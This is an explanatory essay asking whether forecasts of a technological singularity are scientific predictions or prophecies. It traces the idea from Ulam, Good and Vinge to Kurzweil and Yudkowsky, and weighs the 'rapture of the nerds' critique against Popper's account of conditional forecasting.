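# Is the technological singularity a prediction or a prophecy?

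## What does a singularity prediction claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee or control. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and several of them have predicted a date for it. Some use the term for a period of very rapid technical change, some for the moment at which forecasting stops working, and others for a runaway process in which machines design better machines.

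### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of the word in this sense is in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the ever faster progress of technology. To both men, he wrote, technology seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. His one-sentence account gives no date, includes no possible cause other than the acceleration itself, and does not mention superhuman machines.

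In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician Irving John Good (1962) imagined educating a machine as bright as the young Newton, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one. Science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than it ever had. His guess for the date, "for what it is worth", was 1978. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the idea its lasting form, the intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines and each generation speeds up the next. The trigger is the first "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Good expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He was vaguer about the date this time, thinking it more probable than not that the machine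 would arrive within the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, combined Ulam's term "singularity" with Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, quotes both men. Vinge remarked in it that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, the singularity required the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, and without them there would be only a glut of technical riches. He listed four ways such entities could arise: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He based his date mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware,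 and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because an acquaintance, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "within thirty years" can be postponed indefinitely.

Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work needed to improve it. People would have very powerful machines, but none would ever wake up. He thought this might happen if single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, in which case the brain outperformed the hardware of 1992 by a factor of as much as ten billion. It would also happen if the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose was right that machines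 cannot have minds.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil bases his prediction on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. His singularity is a period rather than a single moment. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) quotes his definition: a future time when technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this change to the exponential growth of information technology and dates the singularity to 2045.

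AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a page from a project that studies forecasts of AI, reconstructs how Kurzweil arrived at 2045. On his figures, in the early 2030s a thousand dollars buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world spends about a trillion dollars a year on computing. At that price, each year's new machines add about 10²⁶ computations per second, which is his estimate for all living human brains together. But he places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when a thousand dollars alone buys 10²⁶ and a year's production comes to a billion times the capacity of humanity. AI Impacts finds it unclear why a billionfold excess should bring profound disruption when parity does not. The objection is fair, because 2045 marks a level on a curve, and the calculation includes no new kind of event that year. Kurzweil adds elsewhere that hardware is not enough and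 that the software must come from reverse-engineering the brain. He expects that work to keep pace and to yield a machine that can pass for human in conversation by 2029.

### Three claims under one name

In a 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were mixing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted these ideas into three schools and identified a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

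The first school is accelerating change, and its chief advocate is Kurzweil. In this view, technological change feeds on itself, so anyone who expects roughly as much change in the coming decades as in past ones will underestimate it. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a new technology such as AI will arrive.

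Yudkowsky calls the second school the event horizon and attributes it to Vinge. It holds that human brains have produced all technical progress so far, and that a technology that improves on them will make the future different in kind from anything people know. Its strong claim is that the future after a superhuman mind arrives is absolutely unpredictable, because only someone at least as intelligent could tell what that mind would do.

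The third is Good's intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky counts himself among its advocates. Technology comes from intelligence, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones before physical limits stop it.

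Yudkowsky argues that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. He gives the example of a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which says that nobody can predict a world run by such minds. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, which says that progress after that point would be faster than Moore's law.

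The texts don't divide as neatly as the three schools do. Vinge's paper belongs to all three, since it uses a hardware trend to supply the date, Good's runaway to supply the speed, and a wall across the future to describe the aftermath. Yudkowsky also credits Vinge with coining the word, although Vinge quotes Ulam's use of it from thirty-five years earlier. The scheme still works well for keeping arguments apart, because evidence for one claim is often no evidence for another. For example, a century of smooth progress in computing would support the first claim but have no bearing on the third.

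The event-horizon claim is that we cannot predict what happens after the singularity. People often misread it as saying that the singularity itself cannot be predicted. Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. A weak player can still find out when the match begins and make a good guess at who will win. Vinge gave a range of years for an event after which "our models must be discarded", and the two positions are consistent. A forecaster who cannot say what superhuman minds would do still needs grounds for saying that they will exist by 2030, and those grounds can be good or bad.

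Even the aftermath may be easier to predict than the strong claim allows. In the online exchange *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor argued that people could draw simple conclusions about how posthuman minds behave without coming close to understanding their thoughts. General principles of selection and evolution might be enough.

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) concludes that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. In such accounts, some quantity, such as computing power per dollar or economic output, grows ever faster; history reaches a turning point; and minds appear that ordinary measures of intelligence no longer apply to. The paper sums up several years of work at the Sapience Project, a London think tank that had invited supporters and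 critics to write a volume of essays and answer one another. Its conclusion is compatible with Yudkowsky's division, since the three elements are close to the core claims in that division, which do not conflict.

Eden adds a distinction that Yudkowsky's three schools lack, between scenarios in which the superintelligence is a machine and scenarios in which it is human beings enhanced by technology. Forecasts are often grim in the first group and usually bright in the second. Kurzweil belongs mostly to the second group and Good to the first, and Eden blames much of the public confusion on journalists who mix them up. He also reports an objection he considers powerful, from the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity because he sees no reason, on a cosmic scale, to rank this step above earlier rises in complexity.

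Eden's formula is useful for describing the event but less useful for explaining what causes it. Superintelligence and discontinuity are outcomes, and "acceleration" describes the shape of a curve, though more than one shape fits the word.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Under exponential growth a quantity rises by a constant percentage per period. Suppose that it starts at 1 and doubles every ten years.

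| Years elapsed | Value | Length of the last doubling (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 10 |
| 30 | 8 | 10 |
| 40 | 16 | 10 |
| 50 | 32 | 10 |

Each step adds more than the one before, so anyone who extends a straight line from recent experience will guess too low. But the doubling time never changes. The value is 1,024 after a century and about a million after two, and it never becomes infinite. The curve also has no point where growth suddenly takes off, although it looks flat before and steep now from any year on it.

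Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity. In the next table, the growth rate doubles each time the value doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

| Years elapsed | Value | Length of the last doubling (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 15 | 4 | 5 |
| 17.5 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 18.75 | 16 | 1.25 |
| 19.375 | 32 | 0.625 |

The intervals 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on add up to 20 years, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into that time. The formula behind the table is 20 / (20 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years elapsed. At *t* = 20 it requires dividing by zero. This is a mathematical singularity, a point at which the formula has no value.

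A quantity *x* grows exponentially if its increase per year is proportional to *x*, and hyperbolically if the increase is proportional to *x* raised to some power above 1. In the table the power is 2 and the initial growth rate is 5 per cent a year. With the same initial rate and a power of only 1.1, the singularity still has a finite date, but it comes after 200 years instead of 20. A quantity can also double at ever shorter intervals without reaching a singularity. If successive doublings took 10, 5, 3⅓ and 2½ years, with the *n*th taking 10/*n* years, the total time would grow without limit, so the quantity would be finite at every date even though it would eventually exceed any exponential.

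No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic curve fitted to real data has to stop matching the data before the date when the curve reaches infinity. The curve doesn't show what will happen instead. Growth may level off, or some new process may take over.

Kurzweil's case rests on exponential growth. An exponential curve has no singularity, so he has to choose a threshold to get a year. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", but his picture of ever more intelligent entities arriving at ever shorter intervals is closer to the second table. Yudkowsky's chain reaction doesn't commit him to either curve. He says the path need not be a smooth exponential, and he expects physical limits to end it. Eden derives the term from black holes, whose event horizon hides whatever lies inside, rather than from mathematics. That derivation suits Vinge's wall across the future, but it is less convincing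 for Ulam, a mathematician who was writing for other mathematicians and saw no need to explain the word.

### The question of cause

Critics of these forecasts often compare the singularity to the rapture. Some Christians, mainly evangelical Protestants, believe that in the rapture Christ will take the faithful, living and dead, up from the Earth to be with him. Many of them expect it to come suddenly, at a time nobody can know, and to begin the last period of history.

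Believers in the rapture say that God will bring it about. Someone who forecasts a singularity needs a different kind of cause, and the three claims do not supply one equally well. The event-horizon claim takes the arrival of superhuman minds as given and concerns only what people can know afterwards. Advocates of accelerating change say that technology feeds on itself, but they take their dates from a curve that they could draw without knowing why it rises. Good's claim seems closest to giving a cause, since a machine that designs a better machine produces the next step, but his explosion begins only once somebody has built the first such machine. The dispute is over which of the three claims, if any, explains what produces the event, and whether a forecast needs such an explanation.

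## Why do critics compare the singularity to the rapture?

The comparison is best known from skeptics' joke that the singularity is "the rapture of the nerds", a phrase they usually credit to the Scottish science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod. The joke combines two complaints, that belief in the singularity looks like a religious belief and that nobody says what will bring the event about.

### The origin of the phrase

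A character in MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) uses slightly different wording, "the Rapture for nerds". SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* records the phrase, and Shalizi quotes it in his review of the book, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. The character is sneering at people who have made themselves posthuman. She turns out to be wrong about them, because their rapture does happen and they are still conscious afterwards.

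MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012) is a September 2012 online discussion with readers about *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a new comic novel by Doctorow and Charles Stross. When readers guessed at the source of the title, Stross said MacLeod had told him the phrase came from somewhere else. Stross couldn't remember where, and said he would ask MacLeod again.

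The comparison is older than the novel. The Extropians, a movement that hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology, argued about the singularity on their mailing list in the 1990s. On 2 December 1996, Forste (1996) complained in *Singularity-worship* that discussion of "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity" had taken over the list. A month earlier another member, Lyle, had written that the idea has its roots in the Bible, though he didn't mean this as an insult. He thought that somebody would bring the singularity about on purpose, knowing where the idea came from. The cyberculture of the same decade drew a similar remark about mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. *Lost in Cyberspace*, a book review in MIT Technology Review, quotes an author who called uploading the technologists' version of the born-again Christian rapture.

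Two of the earliest known uses come from members of the movement itself, and the comparison spread more widely in the following decade. In a 2005 essay that the Lifeboat Foundation has put online, Doctorow wrote that he still couldn't tell whether the singularity was a spiritual or a technological belief system. By 2008 the wording had changed from "for nerds" to "of the nerds". Canavan (2008) quoted Stross crediting MacLeod with the phrase in that form, and Richard Dooling published the book *Rapture for the Geeks* the same year. The Daily Omnivore's *Rapture of the Nerds* (2012) defines the phrase as a derisive term for the singularity. Doctorow and Stross, who used it as the title of a novel, were less hostile. Stross described himself as a sceptic and not a hater, and said he would find it kind of cool if everyone uploaded to "AI heaven" tomorrow.

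### The argument from resemblance

The complaint that belief in the singularity looks religious becomes an argument once its premises are written out:

1. Forecasts of the singularity share several features with belief in the rapture. They describe a sudden event, often with a date, that brings salvation or doom, and a community of believers waits for it.
2. People hold beliefs of this kind out of hope, fear and fellowship, and the events have never come.
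3. So people probably believe in the singularity for the same reasons, and it probably won't come either.

Wesley Smith's *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, published in First Things, gives the fullest popular list of resemblances. Smith wrote it in May 2011, the day before the American preacher Harold Camping expected Judgment Day. Newspapers were making fun of Camping while they covered Kurzweil with respect, and Smith thought the two deserved similar treatment. Five of his eight points concern what believers look forward to: the defeat of death, a new age, universal peace, a restored Eden and immortal bodies. For the restored Eden, he cited transhumanists who hope to give animals moral agency so that predation would end, as in the biblical image of the lion lying down with the lamb.

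A sixth similarity, that both events happen at a specific moment, is weaker than it sounds, because most preachers of the rapture are more careful about dates than Camping was. Hal Lindsey, whose 1970 bestseller did much to spread the belief, suggested that the last days would fall within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948, but he also wrote that only God knows the day. The pastor Rick Warren, who has sold even more books, calls speculation about the timing futile. Kurzweil is more definite than either, since he dates the singularity to 2045.

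Smith's two remaining points are the only ones about why people believe in the singularity. He says that this belief rests on faith and that its adherents hold a quasi-religion of materialistic science. He states each in a sentence or two and doesn't examine any forecaster's arguments.

Scholars of religion have made the case more carefully. The historian David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), traced Western enthusiasm for technology to medieval Christians who hoped the useful arts would help them recover the perfection that Adam lost. He treated artificial intelligence as a recent part of that history. Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) is mainly about the popular books of Kurzweil and of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who wrote about moving human minds into machines. Geraci finds that these books share four features with ancient Jewish and Christian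 apocalypses: a world split into two opposed parts, a feeling of alienation within it, a new world that will end the split, and purified bodies for the people who live there. He thinks the technologists took this outlook directly from the religious tradition. The theologian DeLashmutt, in *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, reads Kurzweil, Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler in much the same way, and objects that all three give technology an ultimate significance.

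Geraci also noticed an important difference in what guarantees the new world. Ancient believers expected God to guarantee it, while Moravec and Kurzweil, in his reading, rely on evolution instead, which they expect to carry intelligence from bodies into machines as a matter of course.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier is closer to the industry than any of these scholars. In an extract from his book *You Are Not a Gadget*, he describes a belief common in Silicon Valley that computers will soon be so large and fast that people become obsolete. Some people will merge with the machines and the rest will be left behind, like characters in rapture novels. Lanier mainly objects that this belief is vague. Believers say that the internet will soon operate at a higher "level of description" than a brain, and he doubts that anybody knows what the phrase means.

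### The argument from the missing cause

Lanier's objection would hold even if no religion had ever existed, and so would the second complaint in the joke:

1. A forecast of an event without precedent deserves belief only if the forecaster can say what will produce the event.
2. People who forecast the singularity describe the event and its aftermath but do not say what will produce it.
3. So their forecasts do not deserve belief.

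This conclusion is more modest than that of the argument from resemblance, because it allows that the singularity might still happen, just as a guess can turn out to be right. Defenders who rely on trends reject the first premise, and defenders who rely on Good's intelligence explosion reject the second.

Anders Sandberg, himself an Extropian, made a version of this argument in the 1996 exchange, in the message to which Forste was replying. He wrote that too many members saw the singularity as inevitable, easy and a matter of destiny. He called it a neat idea that fitted some trends, but thought it had no more real support than the inevitable dictatorship of the proletariat. If anyone knew better, he wanted to see a well-researched paper. Because he compared the singularity with a Marxist belief, his argument did not depend on a likeness to religion.

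Jon Lebkowsky, who took part in the 2012 conversation with Stross, said that nobody had ever quite explained to him how the singularity could occur. It sounded to him like a claim that if you throw enough switches in complicated enough patterns, they will become sentient and start to switch themselves, and he wondered what he was missing. Stross recommended Moravec's *Mind Children* and mentioned its thought experiment about uploading. The thought experiment may explain how a mind could move into a machine, but not how a machine could become more intelligent than its makers.

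Stross had made a related complaint about his fellow novelists. In the remarks that Canavan quoted, he said that writers had misunderstood Vinge's idea and used the singularity as "magic pixie dust that could do anything". This is a flaw in a novel because events in the plot no longer need a reason. A forecaster who treats the singularity the same way cannot tell which outcomes are likely.

In 2008, the psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity", as quoted by The Daily Omnivore. He argued that being able to imagine a future is not evidence that it is likely or even possible. Domed cities, underwater cities, jet-packs, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars were all imagined when he was a child, and none had arrived. He also said that raw processing power is not pixie dust that magically solves every problem.

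Pinker's examples support a stricter demand than the one he made. Engineers have a fair idea of how to put up a very tall building or a dome, but they haven't been built, largely because they cost too much and too few people wanted them. A forecaster therefore has to show both that a mechanism could work and that somebody will have the means and motive to set it going.

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello make the argument philosophically in "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic", a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), which Eden co-edited. They consider events that are momentous, unseen and distant in time. The standard examples in Western philosophy are the miracles of Christianity. A person can defend belief in such an event with a deductive argument or with empirical evidence. They conclude that the case for the singularity fits neither pattern, and they call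 those who accept it fideists, people whose belief rests on faith. They leave open whether the singularity will happen. They add that even Christian thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz had little respect for belief without reasons.

In the same volume, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot asked whether the promise of living forever as software is science or faith. The promise depends partly on engineering and partly on whether a copy of a person is still that person. Lebkowsky also doubted uploading for this reason, because even a faithful copy would leave the original behind. But this problem concerns what happens to people after a singularity, and machines could surpass human intelligence even if nobody ever lived on as software.

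### What a likeness to religion can show

The singularity's resemblance to the rapture doesn't show that the singularity probably won't come, because where an idea comes from doesn't settle whether it is true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single dense beginning, and some physicists disliked the theory partly because it reminded them of Genesis. Later evidence settled the matter in his favour. Even if Noble and Geraci are right about every historical link between Christianity and AI, those links don't make the singularity any less likely.

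The singularity's resemblance to the rapture is not much better evidence against it than the idea's origin is. Nuclear war also has features on Smith's list. A full-scale war would be sudden and might end civilisation, and communities have formed around the fear of it, yet the missiles exist. These features are poor guides to whether a forecast is true because they mostly describe how much is at stake, so any forecast of a very large change will share some of them.

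Stross, an atheist, took the opposite view in his talk *dude you broke the future* (2018). He said that if something looks like a religion it probably is one, and he stopped using the singularity to explain the future. He also gave two reasons unrelated to religion: he saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was on its way, and he thought hardly anybody outside a few university departments wanted it. Both reasons depend on the facts of the time, and the second is now out of date, because by 2026 Meta had a division called Superintelligence Labs.

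The likeness to the rapture can still show why people would believe in the singularity on weak evidence. If the wish to escape death would produce a thousand believers whether or not a singularity was coming, an outsider learns nothing about whether one is coming by counting them. He has to ignore their number and confidence and look at their reasons.

Wishes do seem to play a part. One contributor to *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, an online discussion, placed the idea in a long history of beliefs about salvation and urged readers to remember that history. He then said he thought a singularity highly likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He could see no other way to escape the danger from the spread of weapons of mass destruction. His fear may be reasonable, but it is not evidence that superhuman machines will arrive in time to help. Kurzweil has a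 personal stake too. He hopes to stay alive until machines can cure ageing, according to the *Time* article that Smith quoted. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, has remarked that people who predict a utopia always predict it within their own lifetime. A researcher could test this by comparing the predicted dates with how long each person could expect to live.

Critics' motives can distort their judgement too. The novelist Rudy Rucker, who once mocked the singularity himself, called the rapture joke "a defensive move" in io9's *Kiss My Singularity, Says Author Rudy Rucker*. People who make it, he said, feel that others are forcing the idea on them, so they dismiss believers as maladjusted losers who need the world to change. He may be right about some of them, but neither sceptics' irritation nor believers' hope is evidence about machines.

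Defenders have answered the charge that their view is religious since it first appeared. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) replied to the Extropian critics on the same day. He wrote that his views came from experience and had nothing to do with the tradition of the Apocalypse. He argued that people can hardly follow the work of someone more intelligent than they are, that greater intelligence in a field makes progress in it much faster, and that this also holds for the work of raising intelligence. He concluded that there would be a singularity.

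Yudkowsky's second and third grounds outline a mechanism, which is more than the critics had allowed. But they only describe what would happen after someone had substantially raised intelligence, and give no reason to think anyone will. He also told his opponents that every argument they could make came from a "merely human mind". He admitted in the same message that he might be wrong, but nobody can correct a person who discounts all human arguments in advance. Ruling out correction in this way is a much better reason to call a belief religious than any promise of immortality.

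The critics also worried that believers would sit back and wait for rescue. Yudkowsky found this absurd, because he saw the singularity as a reason to do near-term work. Eight months later he partly conceded the point in a message titled *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (Yudkowsky, 1997), after a professor he knew read his essay on the singularity, liked it, and began to talk of retiring.

Other Extropians accepted the likeness. *Re: The end of Apocalypses?*, a message from February 2000, grants that the singularity has many features of a classic apocalypse and that all believers say this time it will really happen. Its writer adds that "we probably really are right". Every earlier believer had said the same, so he would have needed to give a reason why his case was different.

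The usual reply to the comparison is that if the singularity is a religion, it is the only one with a plausible mechanism. Lindsey wrote that God was putting everything together, and no one can examine whether that process works. Good described a machine that designs a better machine, and engineers can investigate whether such a machine is possible. This is a sound answer to the argument from resemblance, because having a plausible mechanism is a reason to believe a prediction.

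The reply that the singularity has a plausible mechanism does not answer the argument from the missing cause. Believers in the rapture also name a cause, so naming one is not enough. The critics want a causal account, a description of the steps precise enough to show what would stop them. Calling a mechanism plausible amounts to claiming that such an account would hold up, which is the point in dispute. The reply also covers only the forecasts that use the mechanism. Kurzweil bases his date of 2045 on the price of computing, so Good's loop could be sound and still not support that date.

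### The comparison in 2026

Critics in the 1990s and 2000s were mostly responding to promises of immortality. By 2026 the public debate was mostly about extinction, and writers who compared AI forecasts to religion focused more on doom than salvation.

In April 2026, Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* compared fears of AI with a century of earlier fears that technology would destroy civilisation, including fears of nuclear war, overpopulation and resource exhaustion. It found the closest premodern match in Christian movements that expected the thousand-year reign of Christ, and judged the psychological effects on believers to be remarkably similar. It also noted that those Christians expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, while the modern forecasters expect technology to bring destruction. The essay looks for a common pattern in how such fears spread, and says readers should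 judge the reasoning behind each forecast separately.

One of its examples is relevant to the missing cause. In 1932 T. A. Rickard, a writer on mining, warned that the growing power of weapons threatened civilisation, without naming a particular one. Thirteen years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Civilisation has survived so far, but the danger he saw in the trend was real, even though he could not have said what would produce it.

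In the autumn, Prospect published a critique of the AI industry's own warnings, prompted by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a young researcher at Anthropic. Coxon said that AI companies were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence" and gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The critic wrote that the public had received Stephen Hawking's earlier "prophecies" as if from a guru, and described a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand.

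Wishful thinking can't easily explain why people would forecast their own extinction, so the critic offers a different motive. People who promise wonders and people who warn of disaster both proclaim how powerful the technology is, which gives the industry authority over how everyone else discusses it. That may well explain why the press took Coxon so seriously. But the critic also says the real counter-argument concerns how the claims are framed, not how probable they are. Such an argument, like the argument from resemblance, can lower our trust in the people who give a warning, but Coxon had also briefly named a cause, and his critics would still have to address on its merits the question of whether AI systems can improve themselves.

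On 22 November 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" and added "Welcome to the Singularity", Mint reported. He was joining a discussion that followed reports of an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. His greeting presents the singularity in the way critics had mocked for thirty years, as a threshold that everyone crosses together, with a welcome on the far side. But because Musk said the singularity had already happened, anyone can check his claim against current events. A proof is evidence of superhuman intelligence in one field, but hardly evidence that change has already escaped human foresight and control.

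Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote about the same proof on the same day and drew a more limited conclusion, according to Mint. He thought machines were becoming more intelligent than the best human experts, but had not yet surpassed people in other fields because they lacked specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experiments. He expected AI systems could take over AI research and raise their own abilities to superhuman levels, and he urged companies to work on safety instead of treating superintelligence as inevitable. Wang's forecast is alarming enough to fit the resemblance argument as well as Musk's does, but Wang specifies a step, the automation of AI research, and some of the obstacles that could delay it.

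## What separates a prediction from a prophecy?

Wang named a step that his forecast depends on. The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper thought forecasts of this form, "if one thing happens, another will follow", were essential to science. From the 1930s to the 1950s he attacked theories, above all Marxism, whose supporters claimed to know where history was going. He complained that they left out the conditions their forecasts depended on and overlooked how much future discoveries would shape history. Both complaints apply to forecasts of a singularity, but the one about conditions is much stronger.

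### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

In his 1948 Amsterdam lecture "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", Popper pointed out that ordinary scientific predictions are conditional. A physicist can predict that a boiler will explode under certain conditions. An economist can predict that a black market will develop if goods are short, the government controls prices and nobody effectively punishes illegal trade. Neither is saying that the explosion or the black market will actually happen.

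Scientists can also make predictions without an "if". A doctor who diagnoses scarlet fever can tell the patient to expect a rash because she relies on two premises: people with scarlet fever develop this rash, and this patient has scarlet fever. If no rash appears, she knows that one of the premises was wrong. Popper contrasted such forecasts with "unconditional historical prophecies", which have no such premises. He said a person could take a prophecy from a dream, and it might even come true by accident.

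A prediction and a prophecy can use the same words. "Superhuman machines will exist by 2030" could be either, depending on what support the speaker can offer.

Forecasters are rarely as sure of their premises as the doctor is, but they can put probabilities on them. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that computing will keep getting cheaper at its present rate until 2040, and a 70 per cent chance that, if it does, there will be superhuman machines by that year. Multiplying these gives a 56 per cent chance of both. If she also allows a 10 per cent chance of such machines without the cheaper computing, that adds 10 per cent of the remaining 20, or 2 points, for a total of 58 per cent. The figures are invented, but a reader who thinks the 80 per cent is too high can change it and recalculate the total, which would be impossible if the forecaster had given only the 58 per cent.

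Popper used the word historicism for the view that the social sciences exist to predict the course of history. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions, but sets aside, the possible objection that Marx described tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable. Some of his followers did claim more. Jordan's *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963) quotes the Soviet philosopher Deborin, who credited Marx with an "absolutely new science" able to foresee historical development, and the Polish Marxist Schaff, who considered historical prediction part of the science of history.

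Popper also made a stronger claim, that scientists can derive long-term prophecies only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system meets these conditions because empty space protects it from outside interference. Society doesn't, although Popper allowed that some things in it repeat, such as the way new religions and tyrannies arise. Taken strictly, his rule would forbid any long-range forecast of a singularity, since one has never happened.

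The lack of a precedent can only be part of the difficulty, however. In July 1945 physicists at Los Alamos had good reason to expect the first atomic bomb to explode, though none ever had, because they knew the relevant physics and had measured the materials. A forecast that runs for decades is difficult because so much can interfere with the conditions it depends on. The forecaster therefore has reason to state those conditions and be less confident, but can still make a forecast.

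### Trends and laws

Popper developed the point about conditions in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints the main passages. Popper says that to explain why a thread broke, we need a law and some facts about the case. The law is that thread of this kind breaks under more than one pound, and the facts are that the thread was of this kind and somebody hung two pounds on it.

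Unlike such a law, a trend describes what happened over a certain period, and it lasts only as long as certain conditions hold. Marx had noticed a trend towards the accumulation of means of production, such as factories and machines. Popper replied that nobody should expect that trend to persist in a rapidly shrinking population. He thought historicists mistakenly believed in "absolute trends", which continue whatever the conditions. To avoid this mistake, he said, forecasters should keep trying to imagine circumstances in which their trend would disappear. He said historicists could not do this, and called their failing "a poverty of imagination".

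Kurzweil invites the same criticism by calling his trend the *law* of accelerating returns. Perone's 2017 blog post, *The same old historicism, now on AI*, compares Kurzweil's exponential laws to the laws of history Popper attacked. Perone grants that many of Kurzweil's predictions came close to what happened and objects only to their scientific status. The objection to the word "law" is fair, but Perone doesn't consider whether the forecasters give any conditions. Vinge gave some when he described how hardware progress might level off, which is the exercise Popper recommended.

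Moore's law shows how the exercise works for a trend in technology. Mollick (2006) attributes most of the growth in the number of transistors per chip to four factors: the area of the silicon, the fineness of the lines that manufacturers can etch on it, "technical cleverness" in design, and technical innovation. Once we know the factors, we can look for limits on each one that a graph of past progress doesn't show. A larger area of silicon is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins the chip, and no line can be thinner than an atom.

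### Can anyone predict a discovery?

Popper's other argument is in the preface to the same book, and he believed that it refuted historicism by logic alone. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets it out in five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
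3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails.

The argument depends on its second step. Popper reasoned that if knowledge grows, we cannot know today what we will discover only tomorrow. naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, gives the example of the internet. Anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of the internet and how it would work would have made the discovery then. Popper admitted that finding the second step convincing was not the same as proving it, and he referred readers to a more formal proof elsewhere.

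McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and the limits of the food supply. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control. Marx's case is odder, because his own books added to what people knew. Capitalists could read them, learn how a revolution might happen, and take steps to prevent it.

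Popper immediately limited the conclusion to forecasts on the scale of whole epochs. Economists can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. But a singularity is surely an event on the scale of a whole epoch, so the conclusion still applies to forecasts of one.

Mises Wire's article argues that the second step is true only by definition. Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later and do not know now, so nobody has it now. A professor could likewise tell his class that they won't know all the answers in an exam, because nobody knows the answers to questions he can't answer. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The writer accepts that there will be important surprises, since there always have been. But this conclusion comes from experience, and Popper's argument was supposed to rest on logic.

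The same article briefly mentions another reply, that some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set. This is a stronger objection than the point about definitions because it shows that the third step doesn't follow from the second. To forecast history, we need to know what discoveries will do, and we can sometimes know that without knowing what they are.

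Computer chips are the clearest case. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* describes how Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, found that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year, and in 1965 projected the trend forward from four data points. He could not have drawn the chips of the following decade, since he could then have started making them. Two of Mollick's four factors, cleverness and innovation, consist of ideas that nobody had yet had, but Moore only needed to assume that engineers would keep having such ideas at about the same rate. Popper's argument rules out forecasting the design of future chips, but not the number of components on them.

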